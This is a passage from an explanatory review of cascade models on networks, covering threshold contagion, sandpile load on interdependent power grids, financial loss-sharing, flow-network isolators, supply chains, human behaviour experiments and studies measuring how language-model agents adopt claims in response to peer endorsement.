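At μ = 0.25, the cut keeps the cascade out of community B. At μ = 0.10, it changes almost nothing, because the cascade would not have reached B. At μ = 0.40, it makes the cascade nearly three times as large, because inactive neighbours in B had kept most of A inactive. Without those neighbours, A's nodes have an average of 12 neighbours, 34 per cent of them seeds, which is enough for the cascade to fill A. If every node needed eight active neighbours regardless of its degree, the cut could not have enlarged the cascade.

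In dense networks, the activation rule also affects how well a small μ protects other communities. With a mean degree of 1,000 and μ = 0.02, a node has 20 bridges on average. These are enough to activate a node that needs five active neighbours, but too few for one that needs 40 per cent of its neighbours, or about 400, to be active. *Generalized threshold-based epidemics in random graphs* (2016) studies nodes that need a fixed number of active neighbours, in networks whose mean degree grows with their size. Under its conditions, a set of seeds large enough to fill one community eventually activates all the others.

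When the number of links is fixed, no single arrangement is always safest, even under the count rule. *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) describes a model in which some nodes fail on their own and others fail after one or two of their neighbours have failed. If every node has two neighbours, the safest network is always either a set of separate triangles or an endless line. In a triangle, a failure can reach at most two other nodes, but a node that could survive one failed neighbour may lose both, because the neighbours are linked and one can cause the other to fail. On a line, a node loses both neighbours only if separate failures occur on each side of it, but a single failure can travel far through nodes that fail after one neighbour does.

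If spontaneous failures are rare and a share q of nodes fail after one failed neighbour, each spontaneous failure causes an average of 2q + 2q(1 − q) further failures in a triangle and 2q/(1 − q) on a line. The line is safer until q reaches about 0.38, above which triangles are safer.

Deleting many links on real platforms may also bring only a modest benefit. *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (2026) estimated how large recorded retweet cascades would have been without some of the links between users. Even under optimistic assumptions, the estimated cascades were not much smaller relative to the number of links deleted. Deletion could reduce a cascade by isolating the users who start it, but this requires knowing in advance who they will be.

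## What changes when failing nodes pass on load or losses?

In a threshold model, an active node counts fully towards the threshold of each of its neighbours. Load and losses, however, are divided among the nodes or links that take them on. When a power line trips, its current moves to other lines, and when a bank defaults, its creditors share the loss, so each share reduces what the others must bear. A link to another module can therefore relieve the module where a failure starts, but it also exposes that module to failures elsewhere.

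### A sandpile on two networks

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this trade-off with the sandpile model, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall one at a time on random nodes. A node with k links topples when it holds k grains, and sends one grain along each link. This may topple neighbours in turn. The next grain falls only when the toppling has stopped. Each grain that moves has a small chance of disappearing (1 per cent in the main simulations), which keeps the network from filling up. Unlike the active nodes of earlier sections, a toppled node recovers at once and can topple again.

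In the long run, a node with k links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/k. If every node has k links, each toppling sends out k grains and causes k × 1/k = 1 further toppling on average, for any k. The network therefore stays at the threshold where cascades can just sustain themselves. Most cascades are small and a few are very large, and adding links within the network does not make the large ones rarer.

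Brummitt and colleagues then took two networks of 2,000 nodes in which every node had three internal links. With probability p, a node also had one link to the other network. A grain that moves along an internal link reaches a node with three links with probability 1 − p and a node with four with probability p, so it causes a toppling with probability

(1 − p)/3 + p/4 = 1/3 − p/12.

Three such grains cause an average of 1 − p/4 further topplings in the same network. The external link, if present, leads to a node with four links, so it adds an average of p/4 topplings in the other network. The average total is still 1, but some of the topplings now happen in the other network.

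At p = 0.075, less than 2 per cent of the moving sand crosses to the other network, but the effect builds up over the many rounds of a long cascade. In a very large isolated network where 1 per cent of moving grains disappear, each toppling causes 0.99 others on average, so the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 topplings. With p = 0.075, each toppling causes only 0.971 others in its own network, and the average cascade there falls to 35 topplings, not counting any caused by sand that comes back.

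In the simulations, raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by about 70 per cent. In networks of this size, that is an increase from about one external link to about 150. (The paper's main text gives the same reduction starting from 0.001.) Large cascades that began in the network itself became 80 per cent rarer, while those that began in the other network became more frequent as p rose. Above p ≈ 0.075, the chance of a large cascade increased again.

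Brummitt and colleagues also simulated sandpiles on two real power grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. The largest cascades in one grid were smaller with eight links than with none, and even smaller with sixteen.

### Better for each network, worse for both together

External links move sand but do not remove it. Over a long period, one grain must disappear for every grain that falls, and each move has a 1 per cent chance of making a grain disappear. Each fallen grain therefore leads to 100 moves on average, for any value of p. Links between networks only change how these moves are divided among cascades and where they happen.

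The largest cascades in the two networks combined grew as p rose. Brummitt and colleagues attribute this mainly to capacity, because each new link lets the nodes at its ends hold one more grain before toppling, so more sand can fall when they do. When they turned internal links into external ones instead of adding links, the largest combined cascades hardly grew. Even with added links, the increase was small, roughly in line with the number of links added. The version with added links is more realistic, because utilities that connect their grids usually build new lines rather than reroute old ones.

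In *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2018) found that cascades large in both networks at once were more frequent when the networks were connected than when they were separate. When sand fell on only one network, the other had no load of its own to pass on, and its largest cascades became bigger and more frequent as the number of links rose.

The best p also depends on which cascades a network's owner wants to avoid. Cascades of up to 51 topplings were rarest at p = 0, but isolating a grid to prevent these small failures makes large ones more likely. If the networks differ, there may be no p that suits both. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the first had the fewest large cascades at p ≈ 0.05 and the second at p ≈ 0.3. Cascades passed from the second network to the first were about a quarter larger on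 average than those passed the other way. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race, with each owner adding capacity to protect against the other.

### Why threshold contagion has a maximum instead

Snyder and colleagues note the contrast with optimal modularity, where an intermediate number of bridges gives the largest cascade. The two results concern different outcomes under different conditions, so they don't contradict each other. The threshold result is about the share of the whole network that a cascade reaches when all seeds are in one community and the number of links is fixed. The sandpile result is about the chance of a large cascade in one of two connected networks when load falls on both and each bridge is an extra link.

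In both models, bridges help the module where the cascade starts, so the models are more alike there than they seem. In the threshold example with μ = 0.40, bridges to inactive nodes kept most of the seeded community inactive. In the sandpile, bridges carry load away.

The models differ more in how the second module responds. In the threshold model with two large communities, almost no nodes in the second community activate until μ reaches 0.208, and then the whole community does. In the sandpile model, large cascades from outside become more common as p rises, and there is no comparable range of p in which the second network is safe from them.

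### Sharing losses between firms

In finance, one organisation's loss reduces the value of the organisations that own part of it. In *Financial Networks and Contagion*, Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) distinguish two features of these ownership networks. Integration is the share of each organisation that others in the network own, and diversification is how many organisations that share is spread across. Increasing either one can worsen cascades over some ranges and reduce them over others.

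An example in the 2012 working paper by Elliott and colleagues shows how integration can both prevent and spread failure. Two organisations each own an asset, worth p₁ and p₂, and half of the other organisation. The total values of their shares are V₁ = p₁ + V₂/2 and V₂ = p₂ + V₁/2, which gives V₁ = (4p₁ + 2p₂)/3. Investors outside the network own half of this, so the first organisation is worth

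(2p₁ + p₂)/3

to them, and the second is worth (p₁ + 2p₂)/3. An organisation fails if this value falls below 50. Failure costs 50 more, for instance in legal fees and idle equipment, and a third of that cost falls on the other organisation.

Suppose the first asset is worth 42 or 36 and the second is worth 72:

| Asset values | No cross-ownership | Each owns half of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 42 and 72 | The first fails | Values are 52 and 62, so neither fails |
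| 36 and 72 | The first fails | The first is worth 48 and fails, which cuts the second from 60 to 43, so it fails too |

Cross-ownership saves the first organisation when the drop in value is smaller, but causes both organisations to fail when the drop is larger. Elliott and colleagues prove a general version of the second effect. Organisations can become more dependent on each other through trades that leave their current market values unchanged. These trades can prevent the first failure, but if one occurs anyway, every organisation that would have failed in the cascade without the trades still fails.

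To study diversification, Elliott and colleagues simulated 100 organisations, each half-owned by other organisations in the group. They wiped out the asset of one organisation, and any organisation that lost more than 7 per cent of its value failed. When organisations had three or fewer of these owners on average, less than 20 per cent failed, because the network was in separate pieces. Cascades were much larger with about five to fifteen owners. With more owners, cascades shrank again because each owner's share of a loss was too small to make it fail.

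Elliott and colleagues tested modularity separately by dividing the organisations into ten groups of ten and varying the share of holdings within groups. Concentrating holdings within groups made individual groups more prone to cascades but widespread cascades less likely. The separation needed to limit cascades depended on how many counterparties each organisation had. Cascades were larger when organisations had three or five counterparties than when they had seven or nine, until about 95 per cent of holdings were within groups. Above that share, they were smaller. At 95 per cent, a group whose members each have three counterparties has an average of only 1.5 holdings in other groups, compared with 4.5 if they each have nine.

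Whether spreading a loss helps also depends on its size. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* argues that dense connections make a financial system more stable under small shocks and more fragile under large ones. For example, suppose every bank can absorb a loss of 2, and a failed bank's creditors share a loss of 10 equally. Two creditors would lose 5 each and fail, but ten would lose 1 each and survive. If the loss were 30 instead, two creditors would still fail, but ten would lose 3 each and all ten would fail.

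### The case for modular banking

After the financial crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued for more modularity in banking. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011), they pointed to computers, forests and utility grids, whose designers and managers use modules to keep a local failure from spreading. They connected this principle to proposals to split up large banks and to the US Volcker rule, which was meant to separate risky trading from other banking.

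Their own model of loans between banks gives little support for cutting links. Its banks lend to each other at random, so it has no modules. A failed bank's creditors share its losses, so each wave of failures is weaker than the one before by a factor roughly equal to the number of creditors. More links therefore make it harder for failures to spread, but more banks fail when they do spread.

Haldane and May consider falling asset prices a more important route for spreading losses. A failing bank may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price for every bank that holds them, and the effect grows with each failure. This can happen without loans between the banks, so dividing the lending network into modules would not stop it if banks in different modules held the same assets. This is one reason Haldane and May also want banks to differ more in what they hold.

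They illustrate the danger of similar banks with a simple formula. Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated assets, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing enough value to bring down a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01 per cent. If both hold half of each asset, they always fail together, and the formula puts the chance of that at 0.02 per cent. Splitting the assets makes each bank fifty times less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both fail. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much more harm a joint failure does than a single one, which the formula leaves out.

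In reply, the physicist Neil Johnson argued in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* that intuition about finance is too limited to reveal where a simple model goes wrong, so such models need rigorous statistical testing before they guide policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports a more favourable reply from the economist Thomas Lux, who thought it essential to use existing knowledge of networks when studying risk in banking. Haldane and May themselves call their models deliberately oversimplified. Johnson's objection is strongest against their case for modularity, which rests on analogies with other systems rather than a comparison of modular and non-modular banking networks.

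### Bridges that block a failure

Sandpile models also leave out the physics of real power grids, where current takes every available route at once. In *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks* (Kaiser, Latora and Witthaut, 2020), each link carries a flow equal to its strength multiplied by the difference in potential between its ends. The potential is the voltage phase angle in a power grid and the pressure in the veins of a leaf. When a link breaks, its flow shifts to other routes and can overload them.

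Kaiser and colleagues selected some nodes in each of two random networks of 30 nodes, and varied the probability that a selected node in one was linked to a selected node in the other. A broken link in one network had little effect on flows in the other when there were very few of these bridges between them or very many. They then proved that certain patterns of bridges, which they call network isolators, block the effect completely. The simplest isolator links every node in a set in one network to every node in a set in the other, with equal strength.

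A small case shows how it works. Nodes P and Q in the first module are each linked to R and S in the second, and all four bridges have strength 1. A link then breaks inside the first module, which raises the potential of P by 3 and lowers that of Q by 1. If the potential of every node in the second module rises by 1, the average of these two changes, all the flows can balance again:

- Flows inside the second module stay the same, because they depend only on differences in potential.
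- R receives 2 more units from P and 2 fewer from Q, so its total is unchanged.
- The same is true of S.

With only two bridges, from P to R and from Q to S, the changes would not cancel. R would rise and S would fall, changing the flows in the second module. Adding the two missing bridges therefore protects that module. *Topological theory of resilience and failure spreading in flow networks* (2020) explains that the changes cancel because, with a symmetric pattern of bridges, every route that would push extra flow through a link in one direction has a counterpart that would push it in the other.

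In general, the bridges form an isolator if the matrix of their strengths has rank 1, so each row is a multiple of the others. A single bridge also meets this condition, which is why both very few and very many bridges can protect a module. The cancellation requires the balance of supply and demand in each module to stay the same. If a power station fails and the other module has to replace its output, flows in that other module must change.

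Kaiser and colleagues tested an isolator in a simulation of the Scandinavian power grid, where the loss of one line in western Norway led to overloads that broke the grid into several parts. They split two substations in the model into two nodes each and added one overhead line with carefully chosen properties. The cascade then stayed in western Norway, and the grid remained connected. Small deviations from the exact strengths make an isolator less effective. In a simulation of the British grid with more realistic, non-linear equations, an isolator reduced the changes in flow considerably but did not eliminate them.

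### When nodes need several types of input

A factory that has lost its only supplier of steel cannot use extra glass instead. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (Kluge and Kuehn, 2026) models this with firms that need several types of input. A firm fails if all its suppliers of any one type have failed, so a single failure makes a customer fail only if the failed firm was its only supplier of that input.

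If there are L types of input, and a firm has exactly one supplier of a given type with probability P(1), each failure causes an average of L × P(1) others early in a cascade. This assumes that the numbers of suppliers and customers are independent and follow the same distributions for every type. A single failure can start a global cascade if

L × P(1) > 1.

If a firm needs five types of input and has a 25 per cent chance of relying on a sole supplier for each, it has a sole supplier for 1.25 inputs on average, and a global cascade is possible. If some firms find second suppliers and the chance falls to 15 per cent, the average drops to 0.75 and cascades die out.

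A new link to another module can never make a cascade larger if it gives a firm a second source of an input it already buys, because one more supplier must then fail before the firm does. But a link that brings in a new type of input adds another way for the firm to fail.

The direction of a link matters too, since failures here travel only from supplier to customer. Kluge and Kuehn simulated two groups of firms in which some firms in the first group bought from the second, but none in the second bought from the first, so a cascade could spread from the second group to the first but not back. In networks of a million firms with an average of one supplier per input, about 25 per cent of single failures led to a cascade through the first group only, and less than 1 per cent to a cascade through both. The second group was harder to bring down because its firms needed fewer inputs. With the more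 fragile firms in the second group instead, about 10 per cent of single failures led to each kind of cascade. How often a module endangers the modules it supplies therefore depends on its own robustness.

The effect of more bridges, and who gains from them, depends on what passes along them:

| Contagion mechanism | Effect of more bridges | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional threshold, fixed number of links | The cascade can cross to the next community, until there are too many bridges for it to build up in the first | The seeded community, if there are many bridges |
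| Sandpile, added links | Large cascades in one network become rarer, then more common | Each network up to its own best p, but not the two combined |
| Shared financial losses | Small losses do less damage, large ones bring down more organisations | The organisation hit first, at the expense of its owners |
| Rerouted flow | Several bridges usually pass on a disturbance, but a complete pattern with matched strengths blocks it | The module without the broken link |
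| Several types of input | A second source protects a firm, a new type of input exposes it | Customers that gain a second source |

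## Do human behaviours spread further in clustered networks?

People in an online experiment were more likely to take up a new behaviour, and did so sooner, when their contacts were also connected to each other. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 participants from health-interest websites and gave each a few anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but got an email whenever one of them joined a forum for rating online health resources. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

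Centola randomly assigned people to positions in either a clustered lattice or a random network. In the lattice, many of a person's buddies were also each other's buddies. He made the random network by rewiring the lattice so that everyone kept the same number of buddies. He used six matched pairs of networks: one with 98 positions per network and six buddies per person, three with 128 positions and six buddies, and two with 144 positions and eight buddies. A single seed sent the first messages in each network, and Centola followed the spread for three weeks.

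On average, the behaviour reached 53.8 per cent of people in the clustered networks and 38.3 per cent in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast, equivalent to about one new member every hour instead of every four hours. Because people in the same network influence each other, each network counts as one observation. There were only six networks of each kind, but both differences were statistically significant. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar advantage for clustered networks among language-model agents.

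A second message made people significantly more likely to join than the first alone, and a third added a smaller increase. People who joined after more messages were also more committed. Fewer than 15 per cent of those who joined after one message ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three.

The experiment varies clustering while keeping degree fixed. In a hexagonal lattice, six of the 15 pairs among a person's six buddies are linked, so the clustering coefficient C is 0.4. In a random network of 128 people, C is about 0.04. But rewiring the lattice also shortens the distances between people, so the experiment shows the combined effect of lower clustering and shorter distances.

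Joining the forum did not require reinforcement. Each network had one seed, so the first person to join had received only one message. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviours that are time-consuming, expensive or uncomfortable, such as dieting or getting vaccinated.

### Memes on Twitter

While Centola compared the spread of one behaviour on different networks, Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, compared the spread of many hashtags on the same network. They used a 10 per cent sample of public tweets from a month in spring 2012 and built a network of 595,460 users, linking those who followed each other. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into communities based only on these links.

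For each new hashtag, Weng and colleagues measured how concentrated its first 50 tweets were. Their measures included dominance, the share of tweets from the community with the most, and entropy, which is higher when tweets are spread more evenly over more communities. If 40 of the 50 tweets come from one community and 10 from another, dominance is 0.8 and entropy is 0.72 bits. If five communities produce 10 tweets each, dominance is 0.2 and entropy is 2.32 bits.

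They compared these values with four simulated processes: random adoption, a simple contagion, a contagion with social reinforcement, and one in which people preferred ideas already popular in their own community. Most hashtags never became popular, and their early tweets were at least as concentrated as in the last two simulations. Early tweets of the most popular hashtags were only as concentrated as in the simple contagion. Early users of these hashtags had also seen them fewer times before adopting them, about as often as in the simple contagion.

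Early concentration was therefore useful for prediction. Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the tenth of hashtags that would gain the most users. Roughly 70 per cent of its picks were correct, which was about seven times the rate expected from guessing and more than three times the rate of a version that used only the number of early users and the number of their neighbours who had not yet used the hashtag.

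The result does not show that communities hold back complex contagions, since a hashtag about a local event may stay in one community because nobody else is interested. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "complex contagion" broadly enough to include the effect of shared interests. Popular hashtags might also spread partly outside the network. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* argues that hashtags depend more on broadcasting than retweets do. If a television programme prompts people in many communities to use the same hashtag, its early use will be widely scattered, with little exposure through friends, and will look like simple contagion.

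### Reach against reinforcement

Clustering gives people repeated exposures but reaches fewer people. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) examines when the benefit of repeated exposures outweighs the loss of reach. In the simplest version of the model, exposure to a first adopting neighbour leads to adoption with probability p1, and exposure to a second or later one with probability p2, which is at least as high. Adopters influence their neighbours for T steps and then stop.

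Suppose two linked people have adopted, and everyone has six neighbours. The two have ten links to other people. In a large random network, these lead to ten different people, who get one exposure each. On a ring where everyone is linked to the three nearest people on either side, two adjacent adopters reach only six people, but four of them get two exposures. With T = 1, the expected number of new adopters in the first step is

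10p1 in the random network, and

2p1 + 4[1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)] on the ring.

If p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.8, this gives 1.0 in the random network and 3.5 on the ring. If p1 = 0.25 and p2 = 0.3, it gives 2.5 in the random network and 2.4 on the ring. The random network then has a further advantage because each new adopter there has five neighbours who have not yet been exposed. On the ring, many of the new adopters' links lead to people already exposed, and the behaviour can advance only at the two ends of the active stretch.

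In a random network where everyone has k neighbours, the behaviour can keep spreading if

1 − (1 − p1)^T > 1/(k − 1).

When adopters are influential for only one step (T = 1), this is the familiar condition for a single seed, which does not depend on reinforcement (p2). With six neighbours, p1 must then exceed 0.2, but it need only exceed 0.044 if adopters are influential for five steps.

Wan and colleagues simulated the full range of values with p2 at least as high as p1, and found four outcomes:

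| Adoption after one exposure (p1) | Adoption after reinforcement (p2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Likely | Spreads further on the clustered network |
| Common enough to sustain spread | Only slightly more likely | Spreads further on the random network |
| Common enough to sustain spread | Likely | Spreads through both, but faster on the random network |
| Rare | Unlikely | Spreads little on either |

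The clustered network led by at least 5 per cent of the population in at most 22 per cent of these combinations. The share reached 22 per cent with ten neighbours, one step of influence and reinforcement from the second exposure. A lead of at least 5 per cent also required p2 to be at least 1.9 times p1. According to Wan and colleagues, studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

Random networks do better when adopters stay influential for longer, because each adopter has more chances to persuade someone without reinforcement. When adopters stayed influential throughout, the behaviour spread further in clustered networks only if p1 was almost zero. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* likewise finds that even a low probability of adoption after one contact favours random networks, and that the result depends on how long people stay engaged.

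Wan and colleagues also simulated Centola's experiment on networks of the same size and shape as his. For some values of p1 and p2, the behaviour spread further on the clustered networks. For others, it spread further on the random networks, spread through both kinds, or spread through neither. Centola's design favoured clustering because people had few neighbours, an email probably influenced them only briefly, and the two-dimensional lattices let the behaviour get around people who did not adopt it. At intermediate values, such as p1 = 0.2 and p2 between 0.4 and 0.8, single runs could also go against the average result. Centola's finding is therefore plausible for his forum, but it does not show that clustering helps behaviours spread in general.

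### Long links when some people adopt early

Even very rare adoption below the threshold can make a behaviour spread faster through long links than through triangles. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) study a model in which people with two adopting neighbours always adopt at the next step. People with only one adopt with a small probability q at each step, and adoption is permanent.

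The first network is a ring of n people, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Starting from two adjacent adopters, the behaviour takes between n/4 and n/2 steps to reach everyone, whatever the value of q. The second network keeps the links between immediate neighbours and replaces the others with random long links, about two per person.

After this change, the behaviour first spreads slowly along the ring through adoptions below the threshold. Once the active stretch is long enough, two of its long links are likely to lead to the same distant person, who then adopts and starts a new stretch. A stretch of L people has about 2L long links, so in a population of n, about 2L²/n people receive two of them on average. With n at one million, this number reaches one when L is about 700. With q = 0.01, the stretch grows by about one person every 50 steps, so it takes about 35,000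 steps to reach that length. On the original ring, the behaviour takes at least 250,000 steps to reach everyone.

Eckles and colleagues prove that, in very large populations, behaviours spread faster on the rewired network if q is well above 1/√n. If people need r adopting neighbours, the same holds when q is well above n^(−1/r). For a million people, this value is 0.001 when r = 2 and about 0.06 when r = 5, so when people need more reinforcement, they must adopt below the threshold more often for long links to speed the spread. When q is very small, rewiring slows the spread because it removes the overlapping links that provide second exposures.

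They also simulated the process on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from US colleges, with q = 0.05. In all five sets of networks, rewiring a tenth of the links at random reduced the average time to reach 90 per cent of people. In the Chinese villages, spread was faster with 10 per cent more links added at random than with 25 per cent more links that closed triangles.

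These simulations used real networks but not real adoption decisions. They also measured how fast adoption spread rather than its final size. Because adoption is permanent and people with one adopting neighbour get a new chance to adopt at every step, everyone in a connected network eventually adopts.

### The case that remains for clustering

Wan and colleagues' 22 per cent is a share of the possible combinations of p1 and p2, not of human behaviours. Defenders of the clustering result can argue that demanding or risky behaviours mostly have a p1 close to zero and a high p2. For example, someone may share a coupon after seeing one friend do it, but want to see several friends join a protest before joining it themselves. If they are right, the ratio of p2 to p1 for easy behaviours is a poor guide to the ratio for demanding or risky ones.

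They can also question how small q really is. A chance of 0.05 per step adds up to 64 per cent over 20 steps, so one persistent neighbour is eventually enough for most people. If people consider a message once and then forget it, the chance does not build up this way. However, Eckles and colleagues report that long links still sped up the spread on real networks when adopters had a 50 per cent chance of becoming inactive at each step, and when q was only 0.001.

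The case for clustering is stronger when adoption is reversible. If people reconsider at every step and readily give up the behaviour, those who adopted below their threshold often drop out before they influence anyone else. Eckles and colleagues accept that long links then lose their advantage, but point out that many costly decisions are hard to reverse.

However, if p1 is almost zero, a single seed rarely starts a cascade on either kind of network. The behaviour in Centola's experiment did spread from single seeds, so it is not an example of a behaviour that people adopt only after reinforcement. Clustering can help such behaviours spread only when several seeds start close together.

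Long links that do carry a complex contagion may carry it in only one direction. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, report this from simulations, even when some people adopt below their threshold. For example, say everyone needs two adopting neighbours, and three bridges join a red community to a green one. Two bridges join different red people to the same green person, and the third joins another red person to one of that green person's green neighbours. If all the red people have adopted, the first green person adopts, and her neighbour then has two adopting neighbours and adopts too. If all the green people have adopted instead, each of the three red people has only one adopting neighbour, so none of them adopts. The number of bridges alone therefore does not determine whether a behaviour can cross between communities.

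### How pooled simple contagions can look complex

Data on repeated exposure can appear to show reinforcement where there is none. Suppose each exposure leads to adoption with probability 0.05 in some communities and 0.40 in others, regardless of how many came before. Most people with only one adopting friend live in communities where adoption is rare, while most people with two live where it is common, so a second exposure seems more effective than the first even though both have the same effect within each community.

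If 80 per cent of first exposures and 30 per cent of second exposures happen in the first kind of community, the pooled adoption rates are 12 per cent for a first exposure and 29.5 per cent for a second. The second exposure seems about two and a half times as effective as the first, although it is no more effective within either kind of community. This apparent ratio exceeds the 1.9 that Wan and colleagues found necessary for clustering to help.

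*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect can produce an apparent threshold. In one example, groups have 20 members, and each active member adds the same amount to the rate at which the others become active. This amount ranges from 0.01 to 10 across groups, and high values are rare. The groups that have many active members are mostly those with high values. By the paper's formula, the average amount is about 0.03 in groups with five active members, 0.3 in groups with six and 3.4 in groups with seven. An observer who pooled the groups would see a threshold at around six active members, although no individual group has one.

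In another example, each additional active member had less influence than the one before in every group, but the pooled data still showed a threshold at around nine active members. The calculations assume that groups are only weakly connected and that active members can become inactive again. But the same problem arises whenever people with many exposures come disproportionately from groups where the contagion spreads easily.

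The problem is serious for the Twitter study, since communities differ in language and interests. It is less serious for Centola's main result because he assigned people to positions at random, so people keen to join ended up next to each other only by chance. He also compared whole networks instead of inferring the effect of clustering from individual responses.

Randomising exposure can also separate reinforcement from differences between groups. In a countrywide experiment, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. This design tests how people respond to a second source, but it does not vary the network around them.

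Observational data can at least show signs of hidden differences between groups. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of one more active member both by comparing different groups and by following the same groups as their number of active members rises. If the groups are alike, the two estimates agree, so a gap between the estimates suggests hidden differences.

### Modularity has had no comparable test

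Centola's networks differed in modularity as well as clustering. If a hexagonal lattice of 128 people is 8 wide and 16 long, with opposite edges joined, it can be cut into two equal halves with only 32 of its 384 links between them. For this division, μ is about 0.08 and Q about 0.42. After random rewiring, about half of the links run between the same two halves, so Q for this division is close to zero. The experiment had no networks of intermediate modularity. It also used only one seed per network, whereas the optimal-modularity result requires seeds to make up a sizeable share of a community.

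In simulations by Wan and colleagues, who rewired a ring in stages with p1 at 0.1 or 0.2 and p2 at 0.5, the behaviour spread furthest at an intermediate amount of rewiring. This suggests that intermediate structures are worth testing with people. But no study covered here varied modularity across its whole range with human participants, so there is no direct evidence that human behaviours spread furthest at an intermediate level of modularity.

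## Do AI agents respond to their neighbours as threshold models assume?

Researchers usually have to infer how people respond to their neighbours from data in which groups also differ in other ways. They can measure the response of an AI agent built on a language model directly, by asking it the same question hundreds of times and changing only the number of peers who agree. If each query starts afresh, earlier answers cannot affect later ones, and the share of positive answers at each number of agreeing peers gives the response function.

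### Ten peers and a weather forecast

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured this response in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They gave the model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it that m of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and the others had not weighed in, and asked for one word, adopt or decline. Because the model is open, they could get the probability of each word from its internal scores instead of repeating the question.

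The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve as m rose. It stayed low at first, climbed steeply, and then levelled off. Banerjee and Moghaddas call the number of peers at which it reaches 50 per cent the threshold, and they found that three things moved it:

- **Plausibility.** For a second model, Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.
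- **Source.** A plausible forecast needed 3 peers if the prompt described them as professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if it described them as people known for spreading rumours.
- **Persona.** Agents with instructions to be trusting and socially attuned adopted even implausible claims after one peer. Agents with instructions to be sceptical never adopted any.

The three effects are nearly additive. A statistical model with no interactions between them explained 92 per cent of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80 per cent in Mistral's.

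If these agents responded to the fraction of their peers who endorsed a forecast, the threshold θ would be 0.3 when the peers were experts and 0.94 when they were rumour-mongers. Morris showed that a finite set of seeds cannot activate an infinite population on any network when θ is above 1/2. If the threshold were sharp, a forecast could therefore spread from a few seeds on a suitable network when experts endorsed it, but the same forecast could not do so on any network when rumour-mongers endorsed it. A gradual response weakens this contrast, because some agents adopt below the threshold.

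The S shape is not limited to small models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found it in two commercial models, since superseded, when they told an agent what share of its peers disagreed with its earlier answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70 per cent disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini at 40 to 50 per cent. On questions about attitudes, Gemini needed more disagreement to go from no to yes (93 per cent) than from yes to no (63 per cent). A standard threshold model cannot represent this difference because it allows change in only one direction.

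### Clustered and random networks of agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on a network with an average of six neighbours each and made three or four of them believers at the start. At each of 15 steps, every undecided agent received a new prompt based on the share of its neighbours who believed the claim. One network was a ring in which everyone had links to the three nearest agents on either side (C = 0.60). The other was the same ring after random rewiring (C = 0.20, which is about what chance gives in such a small network). They ran 100 cascades on each type:

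| Model and topic | Mean final share, clustered | Mean final share, random | Chance that a clustered run beats a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 | 68% |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 | 60% |

The last column is derived from the reported effect sizes, counting ties as half. Clustering helped in all three cases, although individual runs often showed the opposite.

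Banerjee and Moghaddas chose claims of borderline plausibility for this test, such as a forecast of 36°C. In separate runs on a network with hubs, highly plausible claims spread to nearly all agents and highly implausible ones spread to few, so the advantage of clustering is probably smaller for most other claims.

The result fits the narrow conditions that Wan and colleagues identified. Believers in these simulations stay influential throughout, so clustering should help the belief spread only if a single believing neighbour has almost no effect. Banerjee and Moghaddas report that their agents did not adopt the belief without reinforcement.

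However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of triangles, because rewiring shortens the distances between agents, as it did in Centola's experiment. The standard rewiring method, unlike Centola's, also gives some agents more neighbours than others.

In simulations, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the clustering coefficient (C) alone does not determine the outcome. They gave each of 100 Gemini agents about 19 neighbours and started 80 of them with the answer yes and 20 with no. On a lattice with C = 0.73, the agents became unanimous in all ten runs, after about five rounds on average, but they never did on the most clustered network, with C = 0.98. The lattice has overlapping neighbourhoods, while a C of 0.98 requires nearly closed groups. Morris's two examples differed in the same way.

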